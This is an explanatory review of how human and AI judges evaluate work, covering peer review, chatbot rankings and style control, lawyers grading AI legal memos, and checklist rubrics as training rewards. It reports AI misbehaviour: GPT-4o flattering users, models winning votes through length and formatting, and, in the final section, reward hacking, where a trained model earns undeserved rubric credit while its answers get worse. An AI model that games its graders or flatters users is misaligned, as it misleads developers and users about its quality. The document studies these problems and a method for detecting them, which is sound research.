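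NeurIPS makes authors complete a checklist on issues like reproducibility and ethics, and encourages reviewers to consult it. Answering "no" is typically not a reason for rejection, so authors have less to gain from concealing a limitation.

In a Registered Report, reviewers judge a study's question and method before there are any results. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. Reviewers can't favour an exciting result because there isn't one yet. They can also prevent a mistake instead of only reporting it, since researchers can still correct a trial's randomisation before the trial starts.

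Studies have found many more negative results in Registered Reports than in ordinary papers, which suggests that the format reduces the preference for positive findings. This evidence is weaker than the randomised trials of training and anonymity because authors choose the format, and cautious researchers may be more likely to choose it. How clearly the plan is written could still influence reviewers.

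### Experts and AI models judging safety proposals

Judging a plan without results is difficult even for specialists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this with proposals for AI safety experiments. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each proposal was scored from 1 to 5 by four of the researchers, who worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

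Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Afterwards, their agreement with people outside the pair was no higher, at 49%. But discussion made confidence more informative. Strongly confident researchers agreed with outsiders 68% of the time after a discussion, compared with 59% before.

Baig and colleagues used the recorded discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can quickly correct. In another 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighted or combined importance, practicality and originality differently. The NeurIPS form also leaves reviewers to decide how to weight and combine criteria.

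For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the first researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the worst matched it about 41% of the time.

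The 77% comes from fairly clear cases, and experts would do worse on proposals closer in quality. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had also had few resources. The answer counted as correct for each pair is one confident expert's preference, so a model that disagreed could still have been right about which experiment would succeed.

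Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with research judgement. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

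## Chatbot ratings: measuring and subtracting the effect of style

Anyone can vote in a public chatbot ranking, whether or not they know the subject. The organisers can't train these voters as a school or journal might, so they estimate from the votes how much people favour long or heavily formatted answers and subtract that effect from the scores.

The best-known chatbot ranking began as a research project at UC Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The organisers were first a research group called LMSYS, then a company called LMArena, which is now called Arena.

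### From votes to scores

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry formula familiar from reward models, with a single score, β, for each AI model in place of a reward for each answer:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. The published scores are rescaled so that a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the votes. If chatbot A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A should get 76% of the votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

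A single score per model is a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that, across 1.8 million Arena votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those. The scores therefore understate how clearly people prefer a new version to the one it replaced. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the models.

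### A separate term for style

Style control adds a second term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ(xA − xB))

Here x is a measured feature of an answer, such as its length, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that feature. Suppose A is slightly worse than B in quality, with βA − βB = −0.2, but its longer answer gives it a style term of +0.5. The sum is 0.3, so A wins 57% of the votes. Removing the style term lowers A's expected share to 45%. In Arena's units, A goes from about 52 points ahead to about 35 points behind.

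The program can estimate γ because a model's answers vary in length. If models tend to do better against the same opponents when their answers are longer than usual, the program counts that advantage as an effect of length, not of the models.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method with four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore count as very different (20/60, or 0.33), and answers of 500 and 520 tokens as nearly equal (20/1,020, or 0.02). LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale to compare their coefficients.

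| Feature | Coefficient, layout features only | Coefficient, length and layout together |
|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold passages | 0.056 | 0.019 |

Between two otherwise equal models, one extra unit of length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one extra unit of bold raises it only to about 50.5%. The layout coefficients shrink when the formula includes length, because long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text. A formula without length would attribute some of length's effect to layout.

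Arena still uses these four features. As *RSI Arena* notes, style control has been the default view of its ranking since May 2025, though Arena also publishes the text ranking without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company turned style control off by default for web-search answers in August 2025 because style seemed to affect those votes differently. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases unrelated to writing, which appeared in votes it collected by interrupting ordinary chats. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat.

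Length-controlled win rates apply the same idea to AI judges. The AlpacaEval test has a language model compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a regression with a term for length, then calculates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long. Before the correction, one model's win rate ranged from 23% when it was asked to be concise to 64% when it was asked to be verbose. After the correction, the range was 42% to 52%.

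The correction also raised the results' correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker support than it seems, because Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, so a test could match its ranking partly by rewarding the same styles that voters liked.

### How the rankings change

LMSYS published ranks for the models of August 2024 with each kind of control. Some of them moved a long way.

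| Model | No control | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Adjusting for style left the top-ranked model in first place, but Grok-2-mini fell twelve places. Much of its popularity was therefore associated with long, formatted answers. Claude 3 Opus rose, mostly because of the adjustment for layout, which suggests that it had been losing votes by writing in plain paragraphs.

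Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that asks people to vote during their ordinary chats. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length, layout and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

A model's rank can depend on which features the organiser controls for. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text because of how its API delivered answers. Controlling for layout moved it from ninth to fifth, but controlling for all three features put it back in ninth.

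People also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they read the delay as a sign of careful thought, which it sometimes is. Versions of Claude that reason before answering are slower than the ordinary versions and did better on hard questions, so subtracting the effect of loading time may also take away some credit they earned.

Voters elsewhere may respond to different features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models and found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. Bold had the smallest coefficient in LMSYS's data, and Arena's formula has no term for vocabulary.

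### Errors that raters overlook

A long answer may be more useful than a short one, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out whether style hides errors, researchers need answers whose errors they already know.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Graders rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then tried separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, which improved the language models' judgements of accuracy but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'. As in essay marking, rating accuracy separately does little to help a grader who hasn't noticed the error.

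Wording can make an error harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models produce answers that varied in assertiveness, then asked paid raters to mark the errors. Judged against the researchers' own annotations, the raters were less likely to spot factual errors when answers were assertive. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive. If so, this training could make the model's errors harder for raters to find.

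Wen and colleagues reported such an effect in 2024. After a model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 points on programming tasks. But the story experiment is weak evidence about normal training because its reward model did not have the text of the story. Hosking and colleagues' result does not depend on that set-up, because they varied the wording by giving the model different instructions.

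Voters also reward substance. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used LMArena data to estimate what people value in a chatbot. Improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. Running code to see whether it works is usually easier than checking a claim about history, which may be why intelligence counted for more in coding.

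### The special version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had taken second place on LMArena. The ranked model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had not released to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

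LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published the same month, reports that the experimental version dropped in rank once the formula included tone and emojis as well as length and layout. The two versions may also have differed in accuracy, so style may not explain the whole difference between second and 32nd. But a developer choosing a Llama model would have learned very little from the original rank.

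Companies had strong reasons to compete for these votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that billions of dollars of investment depended partly on the scores. The criticism came from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the launch. Arena disputed other parts of the paper and defended the integrity of its ranking.

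A company that tests many versions and releases the most popular one is optimising for votes even if it never trains on them. If 27 versions are equally accurate but some are chattier, and voters like chattiness, the winner will probably be one of the chattier versions. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers may still test several versions under code names, but only a model they release can enter the public ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a model tested this way "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release.

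### Flattery in answers of equal length

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it flattered them. It praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after about three days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automatic tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests that could delay a launch covered flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so their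 exact contribution is uncertain.

Style control would not necessarily detect this kind of behaviour. Suppose a user asks two models about a plan to pay off a credit card with a more expensive loan. One calls the plan clever, and the other explains that it will cost more. Both answers are 40 words long, with no headings, lists or bold. All four style differences are therefore zero, and the formula counts any preference as a difference in quality. If 60% of voters choose the flattering answer in comparisons like this, its model ends up about 70 points ahead.

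LMArena's work on tone partly fills this gap. A language model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and LMArena added these classes and the number of emojis to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every class except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and want it to do so properly.

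These win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. In the full formula, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral tone, compared with 0.238 for length. Tone probably had a much smaller effect than the raw win rates suggest. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004).

Cheerfulness also differs from flattery. LMArena told the language model to classify the chatbot's tone while "completely ignoring" the user's messages, so the classification could not reflect whether the chatbot had agreed with a mistake. A calm answer that approves of the expensive loan would count as neutral, and a cheerful one that talks the user out of it would count as positive. Measuring flattery requires comparing the answer with the user's belief and the truth, as Shapira and colleagues did when they collected responses that endorsed or corrected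 a stated mistake.

### Useful detail, padding and false claims

The formula makes the same deduction for every answer of a given length, whatever the extra words contain. Suppose one model adds a worked example that helps the reader, and another repeats its introduction. If the two answers are equally long, both lose the same credit. Because the deduction reflects the average value of extra length to voters, the first model loses credit it deserved, and the second may keep some it didn't.

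LMSYS acknowledges this problem. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often better, so the length coefficient reflects voters' preference for good explanations as well as for length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two by showing voters the same answer with and without padding. Goldberg and colleagues ran such a trial with peer reviews and found that padding alone raised the ratings.

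The formula also assumes that all voters respond to style in the same way. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) instead models each Arena vote as depending on the answers' accuracy, their style and the models behind them, and lets users differ in how much they value each. A single coefficient for length poorly describes both an engineer who wants three lines of code and a student who wants the same code with a page of explanation.

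Even a perfect correction for style would change only the ranking, not the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on those votes still trains it on voters' preference for longer answers, unless they make a similar correction. This matters more now because, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched a service in July 2026 that ranks AI models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

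Style control also can't identify a false answer. One of LMArena's sample answers is about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has only one. LMArena labels this answer "negative" because its tone is slightly dismissive. The error doesn't affect the formula unless voters notice it and choose the other chatbot's answer.

Arena introduced a separate factuality ranking in July 2026 to measure such errors directly. Software picks out the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena fits one set of scores to both the votes and these comparisons, with a weight of 25% on factuality. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality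 Leaderboards* (2026) explains that users must select this view, because the standard ranking still relies on votes.

Arena checked more than two million claims and found that about 87% of those in ordinary chats were true. Models' factuality and popularity scores had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality rose. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. These results compare whole models, so they don't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers, but they do suggest that a high popularity ranking is weak evidence of a model's accuracy.

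The factuality score also has a weakness. It is an average over claims, so adding irrelevant true claims can raise it. Suppose the long answer to the winter question makes four claims. Kepler's ellipse and the figure of 152 million kilometres are correct, but the claims that the Earth is that far away in January and that distance causes winter are false. The long answer scores 50%, and the short, correct answer scores 100%. Adding ten true facts about Kepler's life would raise the long answer's score to 12 out of 14, or 86%, with the explanation of winter still wrong. The long answer would still lose the factuality comparison, but by much less, and the extra length might win it more votes.

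## Lawyers grading AI work: rubric scores against paired comparisons

People who vote on chatbots compare two answers, whereas essay markers usually score one essay at a time against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers grade AI-written legal work using both methods. The comparisons seemed to work much better, but this may be partly because the lawyers liked long answers.

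### From handwriting samples to exam scripts

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), showed how to turn comparisons into measurements. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of a handwriting sample varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. If two samples differ greatly in quality, the better one wins almost every comparison. If they are close, the variation often reverses the result, so the share of wins indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version, impressions of every sample vary equally and independently, and the distance is

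S₁ − S₂ = √2 × x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the samples' positions on the scale, and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements favouring sample 1. If 76% favour it, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the samples are about one standard deviation of the variation in impressions apart. Thurstone thought this version suitable only for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley–Terry formula also converts shares of judgements into distances, using a slightly different curve.

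In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) proposed that exam boards compare scripts instead of marking them. An examiner who marks a script adds up many small judgements, and Pollitt saw no reason why the total should match the script's overall quality. Pollitt also relied on the psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgements are comparisons. On this view, an examiner who gives an essay 14 out of 20 is comparing it with remembered or imagined essays, which differ from one examiner to the next. When an examiner compares two real essays, their personal standard cancels out. A harsh examiner might give the essays 10 and 12 and a lenient one 14 and 16, but both would choose the second.

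*Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) describes marking as a tradition little more than two centuries old, and comparison as closer to the overall judgements people presumably made before it. Early results looked extremely reliable. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 when 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays. The method was adaptive, meaning software used earlier results to pair essays of similar quality.

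Adaptive pairing can make reliability look higher than it is. Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018) examined two sets of comparisons of the same 150 English essays. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97 and random pairing gave 0.72, but the scores from random pairing better predicted the students' marks in other English assessments.

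Benton and Gallacher also tested whether seeing two essays together improves judgement. They turned ordinary marks from 17 examiners into artificial comparisons, with the higher-marked essay as the winner. These predicted the students' other marks about as well as real comparisons did. The advantage of comparisons over a single mark therefore seems to come from combining more judgements and analysing them well. The real comparisons took about as much time as marking every essay three times, but predicted the other marks only about as well as marking every essay twice.

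In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) point out that Laming did not think people were good at either absolute or comparative judgement. They also describe a study where school students and teachers compared answers about a chemistry experiment. The students cared most about factual recall and the teachers about scientific explanation, but both groups produced rankings with a reliability of almost 0.9.

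### Two methods on the same legal tasks

Yang and colleagues used 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. One was to rewrite a contract clause in the client's favour, and another was to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task that gave points for things the answer should contain and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

To compare two grading methods fairly, researchers need a ranking of the answers that comes from neither. Yang and colleagues created one by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity.

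The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and had to pick a winner in every comparison, even if the answers seemed equally good.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 1,539 | 1,530 |
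| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The win rate is how often lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level or gave it more rubric points. Equal rubric totals count as half a win, so guessing would give 50%.

To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements of all the lawyers who did a task, ranked the three levels by average rubric score or by Bradley–Terry score, and compared each ranking with the intended order. A perfect match scores 1, swapping two neighbouring levels scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders average 0, so the rubric rankings were only slightly better than random.

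Pooling the lawyers' judgements makes the difference between the methods look much larger. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, a majority of the 17 will choose it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, a majority will choose it about 64% of the time, so pooling widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29. But pooling would also magnify a shared preference for long answers.

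Pollitt's argument about personal standards does not explain why the rubrics did badly. Each lawyer who used a rubric on a task scored all three levels, so a harsh lawyer lowered all three averages.

### Why the rubric totals were so close

On a single criterion, answers from different levels usually earned the same points. When Yang and colleagues compared "excellent" answers with "intermediate" ones, the points were equal in 75.4% of cases. The "excellent" answer earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. The order of the totals therefore depended on a small number of criteria, and a few scoring mistakes could reverse it.

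The rubrics may also have been better at checking what an answer covered than how well. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities that Claude had been told to vary, but most of those 67 items concerned completeness. If a criterion gives one point for stating when a contract expires, an answer that only gives the date earns the same point as one that also explains what the client must do before then.

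Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. The average scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 57% of tasks with deductions and 63% without them. Deductions mattered much more when GPT-5.4 graded the answers with the same rubrics.

| Level | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
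| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5.4 ranked the "excellent" answer above the "intermediate" one on 37% of tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. The deductions may have been unfair, since a longer answer gives a grader more to object to. But if the "excellent" answers did contain more invented facts or irrelevant material, they deserved the deductions. "Excellent" is the level Claude was told to write at, so an "excellent" answer can still get the law wrong. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences between levels realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" answers to "good" ones in 69 of 100 comparisons. Both findings support the general order of the levels, but they don't establish which answer in a particular pair was legally sounder.

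### Quality or length

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and "excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. Style control can't separate the effects of level and length when they almost always rise together.

Always choosing the longer answer would have given the lawyers a win rate of 99.3%, but theirs was 66.9%, so they were not just choosing by length. They also did not favour the higher level more strongly when the length difference was greater. Some AI graders came closer to the intended order than the lawyers did. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 89.0% with comparisons, but this could reflect better legal judgement or a stronger preference for length.

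The lawyers worked so fast that many of them probably skimmed. In a quarter of the comparisons, the longer answer had at least 962 more words. At the 300 words a minute that Benton and Gallacher estimated for their judges, those extra words alone would take more than three minutes to read, yet half of all comparisons took less than two minutes. Lawyers may have saved some time by remembering answers, because each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons.

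Yang and colleagues then reversed the difference in length between the answers. They kept each "excellent" answer but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer by about as much as the old one had been shorter. If the "excellent" answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 900, for example, the new version would have about 2,100. Twelve of the lawyers made 300 further judgements on pairs they had already compared, now with the weaker answers replaced, and the win rate of the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

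A simple model divides the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. It also assumes that being longer helps an "excellent" answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed.

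Under the model, "excellent" answers would win 57% of comparisons against weaker answers of the same length. That is not far above the 54.2% win rate for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of judgements. Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths only for comparisons, so length might also have affected the rubric scores.

The 66% does not measure bias, however, because the longer answers may have contained more useful analysis. Rewriting the weaker answers at greater length may also have improved them. Lawyers could have made the same choices in both rounds whether they valued the extra analysis or only noticed that one answer was longer.

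Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years' experience chose it in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have cared about qualities that did not differ between the levels. The difference may also be partly chance, because there were only seven senior lawyers.

### An experiment with planted errors

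Researchers could learn more from pairs of equal length in which one answer contains a planted error. They might start with a sound memo about a client's right to buy shares, then change "30 days before the expiry date" to "30 days after the expiry date" in the advice on when to give notice. The layout and tone would also stay the same, but a client who followed the altered advice would miss the deadline. A lawyer who took no further part would confirm that the original was correct and that the error mattered. Researchers would then randomly assign other lawyers to compare the two versions or score them with a rubric.

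Padding some of the memos, as Goldberg and colleagues did with peer reviews, would show how much length alone affects the lawyers' judgments. The table lists the expected choices of two kinds of lawyer.

| Pair | Lawyer who notices the error | Lawyer who goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (1,000 words) and flawed (1,000 words) | Sound | Either |
| Sound (1,000 words) and flawed with padding (1,500 words) | Sound | Flawed |
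| Sound (1,000 words) and sound with padding (1,500 words) | Either, or the shorter | Padded |

*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) describes a 2009 experiment in which Bramley made pairs of chemistry scripts that differed in only one feature and had judges rank them. The quality of the written English had little influence on the rankings. Judges ranked scripts with blanks about two marks lower than scripts with wrong answers in the same places, although neither deserved any credit, but this difference was not statistically significant. Lawyers may likewise penalise a memo more for leaving out an issue than for getting it wrong, so an experiment with lawyers should include omissions as well as errors.

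### Keeping a record of the reasons

A comparison records which answer won but not why. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could add comments but did not have to. A developer who learns that one memo beat another by 12 votes to 5 can't tell whether to improve the losing model's reasoning or its formatting. Kelly and colleagues raise the same problem for students who want to appeal against an exam result. Pollitt has suggested sending the disputed work to more judges, but they reply that extra comparisons don't guarantee that judges use appropriate criteria.

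A rubric shows where an answer lost points, but an answer can earn points only for qualities that the rubric's writers thought to list. A memo might identify every important clause in a contract and then recommend a negotiating position so aggressive that the other side would walk away. If no criterion covers the recommendation, the memo can still get full marks.

Yang and colleagues cite 2025 work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards. This doesn't contradict their own result, because they tested how well graders recovered an intended order and did not train any models.

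Some researchers combine the two methods. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (2025), Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut had judges compare texts by young learners of English both as a whole and on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. In questionnaires and while thinking aloud, the judges mostly mentioned relevant features of the writing. Separate comparisons show which qualities a text won on, but a judge's impression of one quality could still affect their judgement of another (a halo effect), and judges may not know or admit everything that influenced them.

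For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics based on reference answers. On open-ended questions, an AI model scored answers with these rubrics, and the researchers selected pairs with a clear difference in score. A person then checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the person agreed with the model's preference. Each remaining preference is based on a written rubric, but the method discards every disagreement, including any where the person noticed an error the model missed.

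## Checklist rubrics as training rewards

A developer with a rubric for a question can train a model on rubric scores without first collecting anyone's preferences. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a second AI model (the verifier) marks them against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This extends reinforcement learning to subjects such as medicine, where a program can't check an answer the way it can check a sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the method to Constitutional AI, a 2022 technique that applied one fixed set of written principles to every answer. Many newer systems generate a separate checklist for each prompt.

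### How a checklist becomes a score

The verifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those verdicts into a reward with this formula:

R = [Σ w·g (positive criteria) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative criteria)] / Σ |w| (all criteria)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. Things an answer should do have positive weights and faults have negative weights, so an answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

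Suppose a developer writes four criteria for the question about New York's winters. The short answer says only that the Northern Hemisphere leans away from the Sun in January and gets weaker light and shorter days. The padded answer says the same, adds the angle of the tilt and a remark about Australia, and claims that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in January.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer earns | Padded answer earns |
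|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the northern half leans away from the Sun | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the angle of the Earth's tilt | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions that January is summer in Australia | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Makes a false claim about the Earth's distance from the Sun | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total (of 14) | | 8 | 11 |
| Reward | | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The first three criteria are presence-based, meaning an answer meets each one if it contains the required element, whatever else it contains. The padded answer could add false claims about Kepler, Mars and the Moon and keep its 11 points.

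HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts penalties and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. That gives 0.45 and 0.73 here, but the choice of formula makes no difference to GRPO, the training algorithm in most of the experiments below. For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the model's answers and divides by their standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling all the rewards has no effect. The padded answer scores higher under both formulas.

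### Credit the verifier should not have given

A model is reward hacking when it raises its training score without getting better at the intended task. With a rubric, this can happen because the verifier misapplies the criteria or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies later marked the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

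| Verifier during training | Undeserved new credit, medicine | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong verifier's figures look high given that it agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of all criteria and wrongly passed only about 5%. But the untrained model's answers met less than a third of the criteria by weight, so a few wrong passes made up a large share of the credit.

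Credit counts as "undeserved" here if all three AI models on a panel rejected it. On a separate set of answers, the panel's unanimous rejections matched medical and scientific experts' marks about as well as experts usually match one another. HealthBench, an outside test, also supports the panel's view. The model's score on it rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 of training with the weak verifier, then fell to 0.277 while the training reward kept rising. The score ended at 0.316 with the strong verifier. Undeserved credit from the weak verifier also grew by about 25 percentage points in versions of the model two and four times the size.

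The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by explaining two items when the rubric required three. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied, or a claim that lacked the required explanation. In most of the others, it accepted the right general topic or a related idea in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

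Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, sampled some answers, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of them. A developer could stop training at that peak, which the training reward never showed when the verifier was weak.

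### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A better verifier can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. To look for this problem, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with answers from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

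The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These "rubric-free" judges did not have the checklist for that prompt, but their instructions still defined conciseness and told them to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but it partly determines the result, and people might have valued the extra coverage more.

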